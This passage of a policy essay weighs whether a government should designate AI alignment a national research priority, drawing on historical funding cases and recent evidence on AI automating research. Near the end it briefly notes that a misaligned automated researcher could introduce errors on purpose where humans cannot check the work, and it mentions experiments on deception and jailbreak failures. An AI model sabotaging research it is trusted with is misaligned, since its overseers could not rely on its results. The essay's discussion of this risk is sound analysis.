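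Much more money came through research grants. *The Endless Frontier* (Stephan, 2015), a history of federal support for American universities, reports that this support nearly quadrupled in ten years, from $2.7 billion in 1958 to $10.7 billion in 1968 (in 2008 dollars). The number of doctorates awarded each year in science and engineering tripled during the 1960s. Between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, the number of universities awarding doctorates rose from 84 to 150 in physics and from 75 to 127 in engineering.

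The Act can't have caused all of this, because the growth began before it. In 1959 universities awarded about three and a half times as many science and engineering doctorates as at the pre-war peak. A doctorate took about five years, so almost nobody who started on one of the Act's fellowships could have finished by then. The earlier growth followed an expansion of federal research funding that began soon after the war. For example, the budget of the NIH, which funds medical research, rose from $25 million in 1948 to about $100 million in 1956.

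The Vietnam War makes the later figures harder to interpret. Until 1968, graduate students could put off military service, which gave young men a strong reason to start a doctorate whatever the government said about science. Between 1966 and 1970, the number of science and engineering doctorates per thousand thirty-year-olds rose from 9 to 13.

In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) reviewed four of the Act's ten main provisions for the White House science office. They cautiously concluded that these "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes finish college. This is probably right, but it leaves open how many scientists America would have had without the Act.

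The evidence on fellowships is better. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, used the records of more than 200,000 people who applied for NSF graduate fellowships between 1952 and 2004. The NSF raised the stipend at irregular intervals, and inflation reduced its value in between. Freeman and colleagues treat these changes as close to an experiment because the NSF set the stipend as a matter of policy, not in response to the previous year's job market.

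Applications followed the stipend closely. In the 1990s young graduates' pay rose much faster than the stipend, and the number of applicants fell relative to the number of new science and engineering graduates. The NSF then raised the stipend from $15,000 in 1999 to $30,000 in 2005, and the number of applicants rose from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004. A weaker job market may explain some of the increase, since applications also tended to rise with graduate unemployment, but Freeman and colleagues thought this mattered less.

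Larger stipends also drew more strong candidates for each place, so the winners had higher average grades and test scores. When the NSF offered more fellowships instead, the winners' average quality fell slightly. A government with a fixed sum for alignment studentships would face the same choice between a few large awards and many small ones.

The study is a limited guide to alignment for two reasons. Many of the extra applicants would presumably have started a doctorate anyway, with other funding. The NSF also divided its fellowships among disciplines roughly in proportion to the number of applicants in each, so the programme supported science without steering students towards any particular discipline. Studentships reserved for alignment would steer students towards the field, but the study can't be used to estimate how strongly.

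Recruiting established scientists took more effort. In its early years the NIH sent staff around the country to persuade people to submit proposals, and one official spoke of travelling 200,000 miles a year. By all accounts it funded at least 65% of the proposals it received, and it still found that a shortage of qualified investigators was holding research back. Scientists who already had a grant were more likely to win a renewal than a newcomer was to win a first grant. According to Stephan, this made them reluctant to change the focus of their work. Existing grants probably also discourage many professors of computer vision or databases from changing focus today.

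The expansion also increased competition for grants, as new science PhDs became professors and applied for their own. Between 1956 and 1960, the number of NIH project applications rose from 2,750 to 7,975. Universities began to press the government to cover professors' salaries too, and by 1968–69 almost half of American medical school staff received part of their salary from federal funds. This left universities relying on temporary money to pay permanent staff, whose salaries they would struggle to cover if the money stopped.

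The Department of Defense, the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering, was the first to cut back sharply. By the mid-1970s its spending on university research was nearly two-thirds below its 1970 level. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that the cuts reduced the number of university scientists, the number of new doctorates and the amount of research. Early-career scientists who had defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. The comparison with peers makes this stronger evidence of the effect of funding than the growth figures from the 1960s, when nearly everything was rising at once.

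A field can also shrink faster than it grows. America's National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that an increase in enrolment may take seven years to produce more doctorates. The number of doctorates can fall sooner, because students who lose confidence in their subject drop out or switch.

Like physics after Sputnik, alignment can recruit from an established discipline. But physicists could expect jobs in growing universities and in the defence and space industries, and anyone could see whether a rocket had reached orbit. Alignment has far fewer jobs and no such test of success, and the people it needs can earn much more working on AI capabilities.

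### The doubling of the medical research budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. This gave priority to medical research as a whole. The field already had laboratories, students and a system for judging proposals, so the doubling shows how a large, sudden increase affects a well-prepared field.

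The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008). The NIH made more and larger grants, but researchers also submitted more proposals, so the success rate stayed at about 25%. Laboratories hired many more postdocs, and the number from abroad rose fastest.

American laboratories published more biomedical papers every year, but the number grew no faster than it had before the doubling. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money for basic research, but by 2005 they didn't account for a larger share of American scientific papers. These figures suggest that much of the money went into expanding laboratories before it produced results. They don't show that it was wasted, because papers can take years to appear and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality.

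Problems began after 2003, when the government almost froze the NIH's budget. By 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's real value by 6.6% from its 2004 peak. The NIH gave out 20% fewer new awards between 2003 and 2006 but received more proposals, because researchers who feared losing their laboratories applied repeatedly. By 2007 even successful applicants were writing about two proposals for each grant they won. The NIH also cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%.

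Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with the accelerator model, which economists use to describe investment by companies. A company that expects higher sales buys machines until it has enough, and then buys only replacements. Research employers treat people in a similar way. The number of researchers they want depends on how much funding there is, so the number they hire each year depends on how fast funding is growing:

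hires = (growth rate + leaving rate) × current researchers

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% of them leave each year. If funding grows by 12%, employers hire 170 people, of whom 120 fill new posts and 50 replace those who left. The field then has 1,120 researchers. If funding stays level the next year, employers hire only the 56 people needed to replace those who leave, two-thirds fewer than the year before.

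Students who entered the field when employers were hiring 170 people a year finish their training when employers are hiring 56. Senior researchers mostly keep their jobs, so graduate students and postdocs suffer much of the harm.

A sudden expansion also costs more than a gradual one. Freeman and Van Reenen note that many economic models assume the cost of expanding rises with the square of the speed. On that assumption, the disruption from adding 200 researchers in a single year costs five times as much as adding 40 a year for five years (200² is 40,000, while five times 40² is 8,000). The exact ratio depends on the assumption, but a field short of supervisors has particular reason to expect rising costs, because the first few newcomers can work with the best supervisors and later ones have to work with whoever is left.

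The doubling, with its five years of generous budgets, also didn't reverse the rise in the age at which scientists won their first main NIH grant. The average age was 35 in 1970 and almost 43 in 2005. People aged 35 or under received 22% of these grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. The extra money didn't cause this trend, which began long before the doubling. Older scientists had the records and laboratories that win grants, and younger ones worked for them as postdocs.

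Freeman and Van Reenen can't show exactly how a slower increase would have turned out, because there was only one NIH and its budget doubled only once. Their evidence on the years after 2003 is more convincing, since the fall in new awards and the rush of proposals followed the freeze so closely. Young researchers also seem to react quickly to unstable funding. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes a March 2025 survey of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories, which found that disruption to American science was making them reconsider academic careers, and even whether to stay in the country. People don't always act on such intentions, but students who are still choosing a subject can do so easily.

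Freeman and Van Reenen propose a remedy that would suit alignment, in which a funder adds a small sum to every grant and the university must save it to support researchers when funding levels off. They would also favour younger applicants over older ones with equally good proposals, because younger researchers have more years to use what they learn.

Unlike alignment, medical research has one dominant public funder. Charities and AI companies also fund alignment, and they could make up for a cut in public money. They could also make a bust worse if AI share prices fell at the same time.

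### Nanotechnology and the problem of relabelling

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, where materials can behave unusually. Congress provided about $21.8 billion for the initiative up to the 2016 financial year, according to *Nanotechnology*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Annual funding peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and was 25% lower by 2016, a much gentler decline than the defence cuts of the 1970s.

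Supporters valued the designation itself as well as the money. In *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer*, published in Physics Today, the researcher Sharon Glotzer said the initiative was needed to show that "the field is important enough that we will put sustained funding in", and that the best minds should therefore work on it. Her comment is the clearest statement in the five cases of how a label might attract people. But the signal she described was a promise of money over many years. Researchers could check whether the government was keeping that promise, which they could not have done with a label that had no budget.

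It is hard to say how many people entered the field, because nanotechnology is defined by size. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists had worked with molecules, viruses and fine particles for decades before 2000. Many could call their existing work nanotechnology, and a grant programme gave them a reason to do so. The initiative also had no single budget. Its total was the sum of what each participating agency spent on work it classed as nanotechnology, so officials could relabel projects too.

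Suppose 1,000 scientists already study nanoscale particles when the programme begins. Over the next five years, 400 of them start to use the word "nanotechnology" and 100 people join from other subjects. A count of scientists who use the word rises by 500, but the field has gained only 100 people. Counts of papers and patents have the same weakness if they rely on a keyword.

To separate real growth from relabelling, somebody would have to compare the materials and methods, rather than the titles, of papers the same scientists wrote before and after 2000. New laboratories and newly hired staff would also be good evidence of real growth, since a university is unlikely to build a clean room for work that has only been renamed. Funding declined after 2010, and scientists who then dropped the word but continued the same experiments had probably only relabelled their work. Budget figures can't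 settle the question because they record how much agencies spent under the heading, not what scientists would have done otherwise.

Some of the growth was surely real. Over $20 billion pays for many students, and those students learned the field's methods whatever their supervisors had called their earlier work. Relabelling can also be useful if it brings together people working on similar problems. But it makes a programme look more successful than it is, and it leaves less money for newcomers if established groups can win grants for work they were already doing.

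Funding for a technology doesn't automatically reach the people who study its dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* says some critics complained that nobody was dealing with the risks of nanotechnology quickly or effectively enough. Others worried that so much public money would distort decisions that companies should make.

Alignment, like nanotechnology, has a blurred boundary, so researchers can relabel other work as alignment about as easily as they could relabel it as nanotechnology. Alignment also has several established disciplines to draw on. Chip, chemical and drug companies wanted exactly the skills that nanotechnology graduates had, and the pay they offered helped draw students into the field. AI companies' pay can draw people into alignment too, but it draws many more into making AI more capable.

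### A reserved share for the ethics of genome research

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to map all human genes, is the case most like alignment in purpose, because the government that paid for the technology also paid academics to study the harm it might do. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and led the project at the NIH, announced at a press conference in October 1988 that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The resulting programme is usually called ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social implications.

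*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the Human Genome Project funded this research. The NIH's genome centre began by setting aside 3% of its budget and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore asked an official at a hearing why it had no such fund. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend at least 5%, which made one director's promise binding on his successors, even when they had other priorities.

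The sums were small. The NIH programme spent $1.57 million in the 1990 financial year, about $22 million in 2020 and, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), $23.5 million in 2023. At $200,000 a year per researcher, $22 million would pay for about 110 people. The budget has also been unusually steady, at $21 million in both 2018 and 2019, $22 million in 2020 and $23 million in 2021.

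Academics responded quickly. The NIH published its first call for proposals in March 1989, five months after Watson's announcement, and had funded 25 projects and ten conferences by September 1991. The applicants came from law, philosophy, medicine and the social sciences, where a project needs little equipment and large grants are rare. Most of them could probably switch topics easily. A lawyer who worked on privacy, for example, could start on genetic privacy with the same training and library.

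Before the programme, scholars had written almost nothing on how to think about a new technology's effects on society, apart from some narrow assessments. They have since written thousands of articles and books. The NIH programme spent about $4 million on training in 2020, including on three schemes for doctoral students and postdocs, so the field now produces its own specialists. Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and others set up similar programmes, and several copied the idea of a fixed share of funding. The Dutch government, for example, reserved 4% of the €189 million it gave to genome research in 2001.

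The research also influenced policy. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination, a Supreme Court decision that limited patents on genes, and better consent forms for study participants. Many other groups campaigned on these issues, so it is hard to know how much the research added.

Dolan and colleagues aren't neutral, since two of them worked at a centre that the programme has funded since 2019. They also have no comparison group, because no similar technology developed under the same conditions without such a fund. Still, relabelling can explain only a little of the growth, because there was little earlier work to relabel. Some scholars would certainly have written about genetics without the money, because the project attracted so much public interest, but probably not enough to support training programmes and specialist centres.

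The programme's main weakness was its dependence on the people it was supposed to scrutinise. At first, a working group of outside experts steered it and drafted policy proposals on subjects such as insurance and privacy. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on genes and behaviour. The group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference. The remaining members resigned after an official review recommended a new structure, and the committees that replaced the group mostly advised the institute on its grants. Collins said he hadn't stopped the group from expressing opinions, but that it couldn't have unlimited autonomy because it wasn't a free-standing commission.

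Andrews also reported that Watson said he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Watson may have been joking, but a scientific leader can use a small ethics budget to buy protection from criticism. Some bioethicists feared that the money would make scholars reluctant to question the project itself and draw them away from more pressing problems in medicine.

The form of the grants influenced who took part. A review in 2000 found very few studies in law, philosophy, theology, sociology or economics, and suggested that the NIH's standard research grant might be the reason. That grant is better suited to a team collecting data than to a philosopher who wants time to think. An alignment programme that copied the usual computing grant might lose theorists in the same way.

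Like alignment, the field had no simple measure of success and drew on several disciplines. But no rich private employers competed for its scholars, so a modest grant was attractive. They also studied what people might do with genetic knowledge, whereas alignment researchers try to change the technology itself and need access to it. A government could copy the idea of a reserved share more easily than the amount. Five per cent of the $5 billion American programme for AI in science would be $250 million, about seven times the total funding for Britain's Alignment Project.

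### China's AI plan of 2017

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI also set targets for the size of the AI industry. It had no single budget showing its total cost. Ministries, provinces and cities were each expected to contribute, and their money went to companies and industrial parks as well as universities.

In 2018, within a year of the plan, the Ministry of Education asked universities to set up 50 AI schools or research institutes by 2020. It then made AI a separate undergraduate degree and approved it at 35 universities in 2019, 180 more in 2020 and another 130 in 2021, for a total of 345 less than four years after the plan.

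The new degrees clearly resulted from government policy, since universities needed the ministry's approval to offer them. The policy's effect on how many people learned AI is much less certain. Computing was also attracting many more students in America, where the government had given no comparable order. Many of the Chinese students would otherwise have taken computer science or automation and learned some of the same material.

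The quality of some of the new courses is also doubtful. If each of the 345 universities needed ten specialist lecturers, they would have had to find 3,450 in under four years, less time than it usually takes to train one. Well-known universities already had AI researchers, but others probably relied on lecturers from neighbouring subjects, who had to learn the material themselves or teach their old courses under a new title. The first students to take the four-year degree didn't graduate until 2023, so the number of approvals can't be used to judge how well they were taught.

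AI in China had a large computing discipline behind it and many companies that wanted to hire graduates, so private salaries supported the government's aim. A Chinese degree in alignment would have the same discipline behind it but few employers, and it would have to draw its lecturers from a much smaller group.

### Money, newcomers and timing

| Case | Money | Who entered, and how fast | How well the evidence isolates the government's effect |
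|---|---|---|---|
| American science after Sputnik | Federal support for university research nearly quadrupled in ten years | Mostly students. Annual doctorates tripled during the 1960s | Poorly for the 1958 Act, fairly well for fellowships and for the later defence cuts |
| NIH doubling | $14 billion to $27 billion a year in five years | Postdocs and students, within five years | Fairly well for the bust, poorly for what a slower increase would have done |
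| Nanotechnology | $21.8 billion over 16 years | An unknown mixture of newcomers and relabelled scientists | Poorly |
| Genome ethics | 3%, later at least 5%, of the genome budget | Academics from law, philosophy, medicine and social science. 25 grants within three years | Fairly well, because there was so little earlier work |
| China's AI plan | Spread across many bodies, with no single total | Undergraduates. 345 universities approved within four years | Well for the number of degrees, poorly for skills |

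In every case, the label came with money or official power. Even nanotechnology, whose supporters talked most about the signal, received more than a billion dollars in most years. The cases therefore can't show that a declaration alone would fail, but they include no example of one that worked. They also suggest that a small sum can be enough when a field is new and the research is cheap. The genome ethics programme began with less than $2 million a year but, unlike most programmes, had a legal guarantee that its funding would continue.

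Students responded to money more visibly than established researchers. They applied for fellowships when stipends rose, filled the new laboratories during the NIH doubling and enrolled in whatever degrees Chinese universities offered. Established scientists mostly responded by writing more proposals, which doesn't necessarily mean they changed subject. The main exception is genome ethics, whose scholars had little equipment to replace and few other grants to give up. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists who might work on alignment theory are in a similar position, but most machine learning professors are not.

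Quick growth left students most exposed when funding changed. If a government started 100 alignment doctorates a year for three years, the graduates would look for jobs between the fifth and seventh years, when a later government might have different priorities. The defence cuts and the end of the NIH doubling both hurt people at this stage of their careers, though both fields had far more employers than alignment does.

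Reserving a share of a larger budget protects a field from changes of fashion, but not from cuts to the larger budget. If alignment had received 5% of a programme that doubled in five years and then froze, its hiring would have boomed and collapsed along with the rest of the programme's. The genome ethics programme avoided this in recent years because the budget it depended on grew slowly. To get the same stability, a government could combine a minimum share with a limit on how much the field's funding can change each year, and save some money in good years to pay researchers in bad ones.

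## The argument for designation, premise by premise

Governments have expanded research fields before, usually with money that lasted for years. Whether they should do the same for alignment depends on five premises:

1. Too few people work on alignment.
2. More people would speed up progress.
3. A national priority designation would bring them in.
4. The newcomers would do real alignment work.
5. They would do it in time to matter.

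The argument can hold even if some of its premises are only partly true, but their shortfalls multiply together. Suppose a programme pays for 400 researchers, and half of them would have done similar work anyway. If 60% of the other 200 study alignment rather than something close to it, 120 remain. If two-thirds of those finish useful work before AI makes it redundant, the government gets 80, one for every five it paid for. That could still be worth the money, because funding researchers costs little compared with the harm a badly misaligned system might do.

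### Who makes the argument

Judd Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, has made the argument most persistently in Washington. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the start of President Trump's second term, he called for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" that would greatly increase funding for neglected approaches to alignment and pursue many of them at once. AE Studio describes alignment as "a national asset" and takes that case to Congress, the White House and defence agencies.

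Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, could benefit from such a programme. It is a machine learning consultancy with about 160 staff, and it already runs *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded scheme. Alignment researchers submit an idea, and AE Studio tests it in a short pilot and reports the results to them. It recommends the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work.

Others have proposed a larger effort. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post written when the usual estimate was 300 technical safety researchers, called for "an effort that matches the gravity of the challenge". *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers, as much computing power as the top AI companies have, and competitive pay. Employing a thousand people at the bottom of Anthropic's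 advertised salary range would cost $350 million a year, excluding computing, which is nearly ten times the total funding of Britain's Alignment Project.

### Whether more people would speed up progress

The premise that the field is small is easy to accept. Probably 500 to 1,000 people fit the narrow definition of an alignment researcher, and the companies building frontier AI employ many times that number. But adding people helps only if the field has useful work for them.

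In its job advertisement *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, AE Studio says that leading researchers have promising ideas they can't get to, and that the field's bottleneck is "capacity, not ideas". The company sells engineering capacity, so it has an obvious reason to say this, but many researchers do have more ideas than time. The claim has weakened as AI agents have learned to run experiments. If an agent can test an idea overnight, the field needs fewer people to write the code and more who know which ideas are worth testing.

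People disagree more deeply about what kind of problem alignment is. *Nobody's on the ball* treats it as a machine learning problem that researchers can study by experiment as models improve. If that is right, a few hundred competent newcomers could divide the work. If progress instead depends on an idea nobody has had yet, adding researchers helps mainly by raising the chance that one of them has it.

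*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate on this between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about misaligned AI since the 2000s, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any close to them, probably can't align AI much smarter than people. Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a government that doubled the number of alignment researchers would still fail, and might feel safer than it should. Neither view has decisive evidence, since nobody has yet tried to align such a system. But a government can justify trying if it thinks Irving has a reasonable chance of being right, because the cost is low.

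Academics also lack access to the best models. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project (the £5.6 million mentioned earlier), it argued that the labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI has an interest in keeping that work in-house, but it is right that most professors can't do it. OpenAI also said that no single organisation can ensure that very powerful AI is safe, and that it wants people outside the labs to pursue independent and conceptual approaches. Newcomers without special access would therefore be most useful in theory, in work on open models, and in checking what the labs publish.

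### What would bring them in

Judging by the earlier cases and the Alignment Project, the third premise is true of money but doubtful for a label alone. Most advocates ask for more than a label. *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) proposes grants, computing credits, preference in government contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods, and a share of the computing power on federal land. Schemes like *AICRAFT* could also make it easier for professors to move into alignment. An economist with an idea for making AI agents honest could have someone else build the experiment before deciding whether to spend a year learning the field.

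### Whether newcomers would do real alignment work

Alignment researchers have argued on their forums for years about whether public money would improve the field or ruin it. One critic said they would rather have no funding than public funding.

The critic compared alignment with cancer research after politicians declared war on the disease. Funding grew enormously, and cancer drugs now fail in clinical trials more often than other drugs. The critic suspected that a tenfold cut in funding might mainly remove the weak projects, but admitted trial results can't show how much of the research is useless.

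According to the critic, a field's typical researchers decide what succeeds in it, because they review most of the papers and grant proposals. If a government suddenly spent $100 billion on alignment, projects that were alignment research in name only might make up more than 90% of the field. The researchers on those projects would then set its standards. Good research would still exist, the critic argued, but students and officials wouldn't be able to find it.

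The critic thought alignment would suffer more than medicine. Trials eventually show whether a drug works, while nobody has a comparable test of whether a method will keep a very capable AI under control.

Supporters of public funding replied that inefficient systems can still achieve more than a small group of enthusiasts. Three hundred perfectly coordinated people would have made much less progress on cancer than the large and wasteful field that exists. If only 10% of a publicly funded alignment field of 10,000 people did useful work, that would be 1,000 people, more than three times as many as in a field of 300 where everybody did. The critic would be right only if the other 9,000 reduced the useful 1,000's output by more than 70%. That seems unlikely if the 1,000 can still talk to each other, but it could happen if they depended on the 9,000 for grants and jobs.

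Supporters pointed out that private funders also often judge proposals by superficial signs. One mentioned that France, which has many permanent, publicly funded research posts, had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. Another participant objected that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas the mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct but irrelevant to real AI systems.

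This objection applies most strongly to large sums spent quickly by people who don't know the field. The Alignment Project used expert reviewers and turned most applicants down, so rejecting good work was a bigger risk than funding everyone. A programme worth billions would run out of expert reviewers.

A separate debate over whether to seek NSF money was about academics' incentives. One sceptic noted that serious AI conferences want papers that show something works or explain something already observed. The sceptic expected most new money to go to protecting chatbots from misuse, to responsible use, and to the kind of hazard analysis engineers do for aircraft. A doctoral student would struggle to build a thesis on how to align a fully autonomous agent with humanity's interests.

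Only a tiny share of recent conference papers are about theory, which supports this prediction. But other participants replied that getting AI agents to reliably do what their trainers want would already be a huge achievement, and that much of the work towards it is publishable.

Several people valued the NSF's name more than its money because the name would make the subject respectable. Others worried that respectability would entrench today's ideas. If universities adopted the current approach just before someone found a better one, they might take longer to switch than a small field would. One participant put the chance of something like this at at least 6%. Another worried about harmful research, recalling that public money had paid for experiments that made viruses more dangerous. That participant leaned slightly against NSF funding but thought the most likely result was good: a lot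 of money for pointless work, less for very valuable work, and a larger, more varied field.

Better publishing could help outsiders find the good research. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Its editors and advisers include university researchers and well-known alignment specialists. A hiring committee with no alignment expert could learn from the summary what specialists thought of a candidate's paper. However, the journal will take years to build a reputation, and reviewers are already scarce.

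### Party politics and national rivalry

A designation would make alignment more visible to politicians, which has risks. Rosenblatt describes a quick change of mood in early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance used the Paris AI summit to shift attention from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity". Many officials associated "safety" with slower progress and lost market share. Rosenblatt therefore presents alignment as a way to win, and argues that conservatives will take it seriously if campaigners treat them as equal partners.

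This has a practical advantage, since a Republican administration was unlikely to fund a subject it associated with its opponents. It also has drawbacks. In newspaper commentary, Rosenblatt asks for AI that is aligned with "American values and interests", and compares unaligned AI to Chinese AI as a threat to the country's sovereignty. Officials running a programme built on that argument might keep its results secret or exclude foreign researchers, even though Americans would be safer if Chinese developers also used good alignment methods. Rosenblatt does want Trump to negotiate an international framework and to avoid pushing China into a race, but officials could easily embrace the rivalry without pursuing the framework.

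Wording can also become a test of loyalty. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in autumn 2026 that Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" was becoming such a test. A professor who used the new term in a grant proposal might please an official but annoy colleagues, and the next administration might want a different term.

Governments already argue about AI, so alignment will be subject to politics whether or not it is named a national priority. The political risk to a programme is greatest when it is tied to one president or minister, and smaller when a legislature sets the budget for several years, scientists choose the projects, and several countries pay. The Alignment Project has two of these protections, expert selection and foreign partners, but no guarantee of future funding.

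### Whether the work would make AI more capable

Public money for alignment could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. The forum critic who compared alignment to cancer research was unsure whether a large increase in public money would help or harm the field itself, but thought it would be harmful overall because of its effect on capabilities.

Rosenblatt's essay inadvertently supports this worry. It lists ten papers as evidence that alignment techniques improve performance. In one, a model gets feedback on every step of its reasoning, which makes it better at mathematics. In another, a model generates, combines and refines many answers to a planning problem. These methods are useful, but they mainly make models more capable, and most people would call them capabilities research. If a funding agency defined alignment this broadly, AI companies' ordinary research would qualify for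 money meant for alignment.

Some advocates want the plan to include building more powerful models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* calls on the American government to build models far beyond what companies can afford to build for profit, including ones that might be dangerous. The idea is to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. A secure government laboratory might learn a lot this way, but it would also be building the kind of model that alignment researchers worry about, and its methods might leak.

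A programme that funds academics would probably have little effect on capabilities. Two hundred extra researchers would equal about 1% of the research and engineering staff whom Zeki tracked at ten companies. Even if half of them later took capabilities jobs, the labs could have hired other people for those jobs. The proposed large alignment institute is even meant to slow capabilities work by hiring researchers away from it at the labs. A funder can reduce the risk further by asking applicants what they expect to learn about a model's failures and rejecting those who promise only higher scores.

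### Whether they would arrive in time

The strongest objection to training more people is that AI may soon do the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how fast this is happening. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to help from AI.

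The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. But METR found nothing that would obviously stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The labs' own reports also support this. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By September, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could now do the work of a research intern, meaning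 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that this system could also do alignment research.

Two experiments tested AI on alignment research directly. In one, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the way to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

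The other experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. AI agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, and repeated this to improve the scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

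This is bad news for a student who hopes to spend a doctorate raising benchmark scores. Someone who starts in autumn 2027 would finish in about 2032, and OpenAI's target date falls in the middle of their first year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast of even faster progress by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal trend. On that forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and AI research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. Extending a short trend is risky, but even if Todd's dates were three years too early, the corrected dates would still fall before the student finished.

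However, both experiments involved problems where progress could be scored, which isn't true of all alignment research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments from conceptual work, which means deciding what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. Agents are likely to take over the experiments much sooner than the conceptual work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly predicts that people will keep choosing what to measure, working out how AI might cause harm, and interpreting surprising results. It is especially hard to score whether a safety technique will still work on a smarter model.

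Handing AI work that people can't check is also dangerous. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason. If an automated researcher makes a mistake on a problem where human judgement is weak, nobody may notice, and a misaligned one could make the mistake on purpose. Asking another AI to check its work helps only if people have reason to trust the checker.

People who can judge research could therefore become scarcer. Anthropic found that once its engineers produced far more code, human review became a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much speeding up the rest can help.

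Suppose an alignment project takes a researcher 100 hours, of which 20 go to choosing the question, designing the measure and checking the results, and 80 go to writing code and running experiments. If AI takes over the 80 hours, the researcher can complete five projects in the time one used to take. Hiring someone who can only write code and run experiments then adds almost nothing, while hiring someone who does the other work well adds five projects instead of one, if the field has enough computing power and good questions.

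New students mostly start with the 80 hours and learn to do the other 20 from experience and a good supervisor. AI may catch up while they learn. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of moments when the human had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. People at their best were still well ahead, but the models had improved a lot in five months.

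The value of a researcher therefore depends on how far automation goes.

| State of AI by about 2028 | Experienced researcher who starts in 2027 | Doctoral student who starts in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all research, including the judgement | Perhaps a year of useful work | Very little chance to contribute |
| AI runs most experiments, but people choose questions and check results | More valuable than today | Valuable after learning to judge research, probably within two or three years |
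| AI improves little beyond today's level | At least as valuable as today | As valuable as earlier students, with better tools |

Anthropic thinks AI is heading for the middle case and that the last one is unlikely. If so, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 won't necessarily arrive too late, but one trained traditionally to run experiments probably will. A government should spend most of its initial funding on people who already have good research judgement, such as professors and postdocs in neighbouring subjects. Studentships still make sense in case AI progresses more slowly, especially if students work on theory, measurement and checking AI-written research from their first year.

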